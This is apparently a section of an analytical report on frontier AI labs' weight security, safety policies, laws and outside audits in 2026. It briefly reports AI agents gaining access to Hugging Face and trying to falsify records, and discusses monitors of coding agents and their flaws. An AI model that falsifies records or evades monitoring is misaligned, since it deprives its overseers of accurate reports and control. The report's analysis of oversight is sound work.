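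Under the standard, Anthropic promised to secure the weights file and also the chain of software and hardware behind its models, so that only trusted code would run. It expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work, and it planned independent tests by expert attackers.

The policy left most details open. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a longer list of planned controls, which it called non-binding. The list included scans of all incoming software packages, provenance records for packages, and fake model weights as a trap for intruders. Some of these controls would help against attacks like the malicious Axios release. But under the standard, they were meant to protect model weights, so a leak of Claude Code's source would probably not have violated it.

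Version 2.2 also narrowed the standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it. It excluded all insiders who can get access to weights, whereas earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the danger it had in mind requires many people to get hold of an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

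This argument underrates theft, because a single employee who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model for good.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The main security provisions compare as follows:

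| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4, company plan | Version 3.4, industry recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | ASL-3 standard, or delete the weights | ASL-3 protections or better, plus research on stronger security | About RAND SL4 at two higher thresholds |
| Tampering | Trusted code and hardware in development | Central records of critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Protection against unauthorized changes to models, even by top insiders |
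| Internal use | Safeguards for employees as well as customers | Risk Reports on monitoring and on the models' behaviour | Usage rules that bind everyone, including the chief executive |
| Release of apps and tools | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Security incidents | Internal procedures and drills | Later Risk Reports on changes and lapses in protection | No specific rule |

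Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. SL4 security should stop routine operations by leading state hacking agencies. The recommendation is conditional because labs would not need to guard against theft by each other if they all followed a credible safety regime.

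The recommendations are also much stricter about insiders than version 2.2. At the research threshold, a lab should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That argument has to cover secret changes to a model and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Meeting this recommendation would address several of the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

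But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one lab paused development to improve its protections while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful lab would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This is a better argument against a long pause than against security. Requiring two-person approval for a release or using a separate signing machine adds little work and doesn't require a lab to stop training. Other measures are more burdensome, since researchers on an isolated network cannot easily install software or work from home. Protecting one lab also achieves less if a thief can steal a similar model from a competitor. But when a lab is clearly ahead, there is no similar model to steal, so a competitor's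 poor security doesn't justify poor security at the leading lab.

Anthropic partly accepts this point. It promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match their level of protection, delaying if necessary. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, which would be even harder for outsiders to judge.

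The new policy has no detailed list of security controls for future models either. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. A fixed list ages quickly, and a lab that followed one from 2023 might have had no defence against its own agents. But an outsider can more easily check whether a lab has a particular control than whether its argument is strong.

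In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He welcomes the mention of SL4 and of controls on chief executives, but considers the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He adds that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

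Anthropic would probably answer that no single company can keep the world safe, but that doesn't explain why it should do less than it recommends where it could act alone.

The criticism is slightly overstated, because some promises remain. Anthropic says it will keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also promises either to follow the practices described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report three to six months later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security, sandboxes and code review, so this second promise applies to a good part of the pipeline. But a lab that is allowed to report a lapse months later has less reason to prevent it than one that must stop training.

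### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic soon reached one of the thresholds for which it recommends SL4. It considers the research threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If a normal year of progress improves models as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would, a year at twice that rate would improve them as much as an 81-fold increase.

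On November 10, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on expectations of future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold would be crossed later.

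Security at the leading labs appears to be well below SL4. In December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report.

The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. For those models, the policy required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic had promised not to train such a model without adequate protection. The two policies define the threshold differently, so the old one might not have forced a pause in November. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for security research, central records, tests and an external review, but doesn't require Anthropic to reach SL4 or stop training.

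Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. His main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision.

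According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, is moving over 100 more, and is setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says the six-week delay applies to the public release. The essay passages it quotes describe other delays, in which Anthropic held back some launches until it had better misuse classifiers and limited one model's internal use while it strengthened monitoring.

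The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for security when no rule requires it. It doesn't show that the company would do so again under more pressure. Anthropic alone also decides what counts as enough progress by January.

### Security goals in Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic sets out its more concrete plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not treat as hard commitments. The broadest security goal is to make "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027, to harden Anthropic's systems against attacks on its model weights and training. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres and running more of its own machines.

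A goal of "a strong majority" lets Anthropic leave out some improvements, and an attacker may need only one of them to be missing. Anthropic writes in the same goal that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link".

Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This goal covers more of the pipeline than any of Anthropic's others. With such records, the staff who led OpenAI's response in July could have learned what other teams had already noticed. But an intruder could use the records as a detailed guide to the lab, and the AI searching them could miss or hide something, so Anthropic has to protect both the records and the AI.

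The plan for isolated networks changed several times. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the earlier versions:

| Date (2026) | Plan or result |
|---|---|
| February 19 | A small mock research environment with isolated networks and strong physical security is one of several candidate projects |
| April 2 | Anthropic chooses the project and plans an inventory of parts, costs and timelines by May 15 |
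| May 5 | It moves the deadline to September 30 to put staff on general hardening, and doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years |
| October 19 | It reports that it has broadly achieved the main parts of the goal |

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much the environments slow people down. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, but it had not focused on the physical security that its original plan included. It now intends to put inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future".

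Anthropic had good reason to delay the project in May, because ordinary hardening helps sooner. But the doubts it expressed then matter for its SL4 recommendation, since strong isolation is one of the more obvious defences against a state. Anthropic expected to reach the research threshold "as soon as early 2027" but met it in November 2026, before the deadlines for its central records and general hardening.

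Anthropic used to run a separate process to check samples of its training data for conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It no longer does so routinely because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This saves effort, but a second check can be worth keeping even if it rarely finds anything, particularly after Anthropic found problems with more than 10% of its main training tasks in the spring.

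### Frameworks at other labs

Other labs have similar policies and revise them often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards and security controls before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it requires them during development too, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had defined a sufficient standard for them. GPT-6 Astra has since reached Critical capability in hacking. Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

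Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale more directly. It recommends security of about SL2 for models that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, about SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and about SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind warns that these measures have much less value if only one lab adopts them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not acting alone.

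Meta and xAI were less specific. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to protect those models against hacking and theft. For models in its critical category, it promised this protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025, xAI set a standard of preventing a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Neither promise would have prevented Grok's failures that year, which came from changes to prompts and server code.

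In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria came from risk management in safety-critical industries and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated clearly when it would pause development.

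The grades measure what companies wrote down and how well it matches those industries, so a lab with good security and a vague document would score badly. They also cover risk management as a whole, so a low score doesn't mean a lab's weights are easy to steal. Vagueness is still a fault for readers who have only the document, because nobody can hold a company to an unclear promise.

### European rules

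The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act applies to all of them whether or not they signed.

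A company that signs the Code has to name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state support. The Code lists protections for unreleased weights, such as a register of every device that stores them, strict access controls and encryption. It also covers background checks on staff, sandboxes that keep models from escaping, and checks for tampering with training data. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same goals.

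The Code therefore covers theft, tampering and internal use in more detail than most company policies. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has five days to send the authorities a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

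### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer works to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security. The framework must also address catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers must send the state regular summaries of how they assess that risk.

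The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue of around $500 million or more. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has presented this limit as a way to spare smaller companies. SB 53 also requires that the developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

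A company can violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, so the law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to promise less, or to keep their more ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic states in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking a promise in that policy does not automatically violate the law.

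New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it close to SB 53. The act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

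### How the laws apply to recent failures

California's SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents", but it counts the theft of model weights as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a lab's best model, the lab would have no duty under this rule to report the theft until someone was hurt, which would be too late for the report to serve as a warning.

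The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model, so the attack on Hugging Face would not count on that ground. It might count under another part of SB 53, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, but the law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and a company could dispute that it did. The attack fits more easily under the EU's Code, whose rule on serious breaches refers directly to cyberattacks.

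None of the three regimes has specific rules on how a lab signs, packages or publishes an app, so the exposure of OpenAI's signing certificates and the Claude Code leak fall largely outside them. General laws on software and personal data may still apply. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software products, though its main duties don't begin until December 2027.

The policies and laws have a similar gap for prompt changes. The rules on weights don't apply when an employee edits a system prompt, and a chatbot that insults people or spreads a conspiracy theory is far less serious than the catastrophes SB 53 addresses. If the edit had turned off a safeguard against biological weapons, the framework's promises about safeguards would matter, but the state probably wouldn't learn of it unless the company reported it.

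Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for a broader duty, under which frontier developers should "secure their whole development environment" against threats from inside and outside, test their defences regularly and share the details with a government agency. This duty would cover build systems and research environments, which current American rules cover only partly. Amodei has since gone further, calling for the power to block the training or deployment of models at certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for not committing to SL4.

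## What outsiders can conclude about a lab's safety claims

A law can require a lab to publish and follow a safety framework, but the public still has little chance to check what happens inside the lab. Outsiders can't inspect how it protects its model weights. They do see some of its mistakes, and have to decide how much they can infer from those mistakes about what they can't see.

### How much one leak shows

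Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to govern its weight security well or badly. The lab then accidentally publishes internal source code in a software package. The observer guesses that 10% of well-governed labs and 20% of badly governed ones have such a leak in a given year. All the numbers here are invented.

Take 200 labs, half of each kind. In a year, 10 well-governed labs and 20 badly governed ones have a leak. Of the 30 labs that leaked, 10 are well governed, so the chance of good governance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Bayes' theorem, the general rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result in odds:

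odds after the leak = odds before × (leak rate if well governed ÷ leak rate if badly governed) = 1 × (0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 equal a probability of 1/3. The result depends only on the ratio between the leak rates, so rates of 1% and 2% would give the same probability.

Now suppose that different teams look after the packages and the weights, with different controls. A leak might then be equally likely, say 15%, whether the lab governs its weights well or badly. Fifteen labs of each kind have a leak, so the chance that a lab with a leak governs its weights well stays at 1/2.

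An observer usually doesn't know which of these assumptions fits a particular lab. If both seem equally plausible, the leak rates average 12.5% and 17.5%, and the chance of good governance falls to about 42%. That justifies some extra suspicion but not a confident conclusion.

A year without a leak is even weaker evidence of good governance. Under the first assumption, 90 of the well-governed labs and 80 of the badly governed ones would go the year without a leak, so the chance that a leak-free lab is well governed rises only to 53%.

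A second leak would lower it from 1/3 to 1/5 if the two leaks were independent. They often aren't, because one missing check can cause both. But a repeat shows that the lab didn't fix a fault it knew about, and that failure is more likely than a single slip to affect other teams.

### Which incidents bear on weight security

An incident is more informative if it involves people, systems or habits that also protect the weights. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

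| Incident | Possible link to weight security | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from a routing bug | Hardly any | Very weak |
| Source code in a public package | General care over checks | Weak |
| The same kind of leak again | Whether the lab fixes known faults | Moderate |
| An employee who can skip review of a prompt | Whether software enforces the two-person rule | Moderate |
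| Malware on employees' laptops | A stolen login can be the first step towards the weights | Moderate |
| A forum login that leads to internal code | Perhaps the same identity system | Moderate |
| Agents with administrator rights in a research environment | Machines close to those that hold checkpoints | Strong |

Even the last row is inconclusive, because a lab can put further barriers between its test machines and its weights. Nobody can calculate the true ratios, since that would take records of both minor leaks and weight thefts at many labs, and there is no confirmed public case of weight theft.

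### A common culture or separate controls

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks incidents have a common cause. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The reasoning behind these allegations is plausible, because the same executives set the budgets and deadlines for every team, and a company that rushes its apps may rush its security work too.

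The opposing view is that labs rightly guard product code and weights differently. Requiring privileged accounts to log in every hour protects weights but doesn't keep a debugging file out of a software package. A lab might even have a careless app team because it moved its best security engineers to protecting the weights.

Security failures are stronger evidence of a problem in a lab's overall culture when they come from several unrelated teams. A single packaging error is weak evidence about a company's executives. Failures in packaging, website settings, contractor accounts and test environments within a few months are harder to blame on one team. Outsiders should still take the lab's size into account, because a lab with more products and staff has more chances to make mistakes.

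### Honest disclosure and justified secrecy

Judging labs by their number of published incidents can penalize the better-governed ones. Suppose again that well-governed labs have a 10% chance of an incident each year and badly governed labs have a 20% chance. If well-governed labs detect and publish 90% of their incidents and badly governed labs publish 45%, either kind has a 9% chance of a published incident in a year, so an observer learns nothing about governance from seeing one. If badly governed labs publish only 20%, their chance falls to 4%, and a published incident raises the probability that the lab is well governed from 50% to 69%.

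An observer should give a lab some credit for disclosing an incident only if the lab could have kept it quiet. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the break-ins it found by searching its old test records, but none for disclosing the Claude Code leak, which outsiders found themselves.

Secrecy about defences is harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is partly right, since an intruder who knows how much outbound data sets off an alarm can stay just below that amount. But redacting such details can also hide an embarrassing weakness, and a reader can't tell whether it does.

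A trusted reviewer can help by reading the redacted text and stating whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR then know that the redactions don't conceal a reason to reject the result, but they still have to rely on METR having seen everything relevant.

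### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

In late 2025, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether Anthropic met its ASL-3 security standard. Under the standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A critic pointed out that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and argued that a senior executive at one of them could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines that hold the weights. The critic said that Anthropic was breaking its promise if it could not stop such a team.

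An Anthropic employee replied that the standard excluded this threat. Since May 2025 it had excluded insiders who can get access to weights, and the employee thought staff at a cloud provider could count as insiders. The employee also thought the threat mattered little at that stage, because the main worry about models of that ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

The critic answered that "insider" normally means an employee or perhaps a contractor. None of the roughly 5 to 15 people the critic had asked shared Anthropic's reading. The critic estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard instead of 50 to 100. It would also have the odd result that if Anthropic handed its weights to a competitor, the competitor's chief executive would count as an insider whom the standard did not cover.

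The critic estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three cloud providers would consider attempting a theft worth the risk in the following year. Nobody in the dispute claimed that a provider had already stolen anything. Another participant thought even 6% was far too high, because an attempt would probably be a felony and getting caught would hurt Microsoft much more than the theft could benefit it. The critic replied that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, as in Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

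The critic's reading fits the text better, because the text refers to "internal employees" and lists corporate espionage as a separate threat. The employee may well be right that the danger was small, and the critic agreed that leaving out large competitors could be a reasonable choice if Anthropic said so clearly. The employee promised to push for a clarification, but the two never agreed on what the existing standard meant. Readers can't tell whether a lab has met a standard unless they know whom it covers.

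### Security in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published a few months after the dispute, leaves both readings of the old standard possible. The report again excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights, and again doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as such insiders. It puts corporate espionage within the scope of its protections and lists cloud infrastructure as one of six routes of attack.

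The report does give outsiders a useful list of ten controls on weights. Besides two-person approval, limits on outbound data and physical security keys, these include:

- **Approved devices.** Only computers that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- **Short sessions.** Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- **Storage limits.** Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the protected area.
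- **Network location.** Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks, even if the login is valid.

The last control is aimed at the kind of theft the TanStack malware attempted, because it should make a stolen token useless on the thief's own machine. It does less against an intruder who works through an employee's approved computer.

Anthropic redacted all of one appendix, including its title, and part of the description of two-person approval. It gives public safety as the reason for both. A reader therefore can't tell, for example, whether some accounts are exempt from the second approval.

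The appendix on weight security also contains no test results, so a reader learns which controls exist but not how well they work. Anthropic was more open about its monitoring of coding agents. A model that checks the agents' actions caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in a pilot test. In real use it raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic also admits that employees' review of agents' commands appears weak, because almost all the commands are harmless. It could publish similar figures for weight security, such as how often a simulated thief got past each control, without revealing the methods used.

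Outside review has concentrated on parts of the report other than the security appendix. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research but not the appendix. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its staff saw five passages that are missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers weight security again. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but that review does not check the security controls either.

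### Certificates, red teams and bug bounties

Companies in other industries often use certificates to show that their security is sound. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its weight-security program with all three, which is a weaker claim than saying an auditor had certified it.

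A certificate can show that a company follows its procedures, such as cancelling accounts when employees leave, but not that those procedures would stop an attack by a state. *AI Security Priorities* adds that standard audits don't fit risks such as poisoned training data, and that companies may learn to satisfy an auditor's checklist without improving their defences.

Red teams, who attack a system with the owner's permission, give more direct evidence. If they reach the weights, the lab has a weakness. If they fail, the strength of the evidence depends on how good they were. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious route to the weights exists. If a strong team that would find an existing route 60% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 29%. If a weak team that would find one 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 47%. A lab's statement that its red team found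 no route to the weights is therefore nearly worthless without details of the team's budget, time and permissions.

Labs have a reason to choose weaker security tests. *AI Security Priorities* warns that organisations often give red teams too little money, forbid realistic attacks or don't make anyone fix what the team finds. It states that no commercial team can fully simulate attacks by the most capable states. It suggests giving testers a head start, such as an insider's login or knowledge of the internal systems. Government red teams could also use intelligence about real attackers.

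Bug bounties attract many more testers, but only to the systems that a lab includes. OpenAI's program excluded the forum where the Hacktron researchers began, and the bounty described in Anthropic's February report tests classifiers. If a bounty program produces few reports, the reason may be good security, low payments or a narrow scope.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR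 can publicly object to.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations. These are their stated tasks and those of Anthropic's evaluators:

| Evaluator | Lab | Stated task | Infrastructure security |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Not named, but possible |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter | No |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Not named |
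| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against the company, and whether it would notice | Monitoring only |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | No |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | No |

None of these tasks explicitly includes the build system, signing keys or protection against weight theft. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Monitoring is part of the infrastructure, and better monitoring could have stopped the Hugging Face attack much sooner. But an evaluator could approve the monitoring without learning who can copy a checkpoint.

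METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. That permission seems broad enough to cover a failure to secure model weights, if METR chooses to look for one and has people with the right skills.

Evaluators can also have access to a lab's infrastructure without being asked to test its security. They can use a computing cluster for months without trying to break into it. METR has asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), but it wants this access to run its own experiments on models.

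Earlier pilots show that outside testing can find flaws in a lab's safety systems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes and published only a summary.

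OpenAI's terms for Apollo are stricter than Anthropic's for METR. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from them if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. OpenAI could easily cite security risks if an evaluator asked how it protects its weights. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

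Critics say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships (both reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Access to Slack would be particularly useful for judging security, because staff who notice a fault often mention it there first. Thezvi welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

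The labs choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work, although the company considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic also wrote in the October announcement that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over publication on October 5. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions.

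Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disputes Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. He argues that large banks get teams of resident examiners and have processes that have been examined for decades, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell's company sells security services, but his point about numbers is fair. Six people can check a few important claims well, but not every system that might give access to the weights.

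### How experts ranked company audits

*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda by the security company Irregular, RAND and others, includes a ranking of how useful security audits of AI companies would be. Its researchers interviewed five experts, then gathered 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate possible projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing work on it. The agenda then calculates:

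cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, with a score of 36.83. They ranked second in cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74, behind a shared library of security resources (2.29) and ahead of specifications for elite red teams (1.27). The published list of the ten most cost-effective projects omits the audit protocols and puts the red-team specifications second, apparently because the audit protocols already appear on the importance list.

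The exact ranks are sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If seven of ten people give a project a 4 and three give it a 5, it scores 37, about the same as audits did. If one person changes a 4 to a 5, the score rises to 46, enough to tie for third place. The experts also disagreed more about audits than about the average project.

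Three of the authors would profit from the advice because they work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier labs and governments. Two of them are co-founders with shares in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclose all this, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The conflict is a reason to discount the ranking somewhat, but the argument for audits doesn't depend on it, because outsiders do lack a reliable way to check a lab's security.

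The agenda also proposes safeguards to keep auditors, including its own authors, from becoming too close to their customers. Auditors would rotate, firms that audit a lab would not also advise it, and governments could make spot checks. The agenda recommends studying whether different auditors reach the same verdict and whether labs that pass have fewer incidents. Without such studies, nobody knows how much more likely a well-governed lab is to pass than a badly governed one, so an observer can't work out how much a pass should raise the odds that a lab is well governed.
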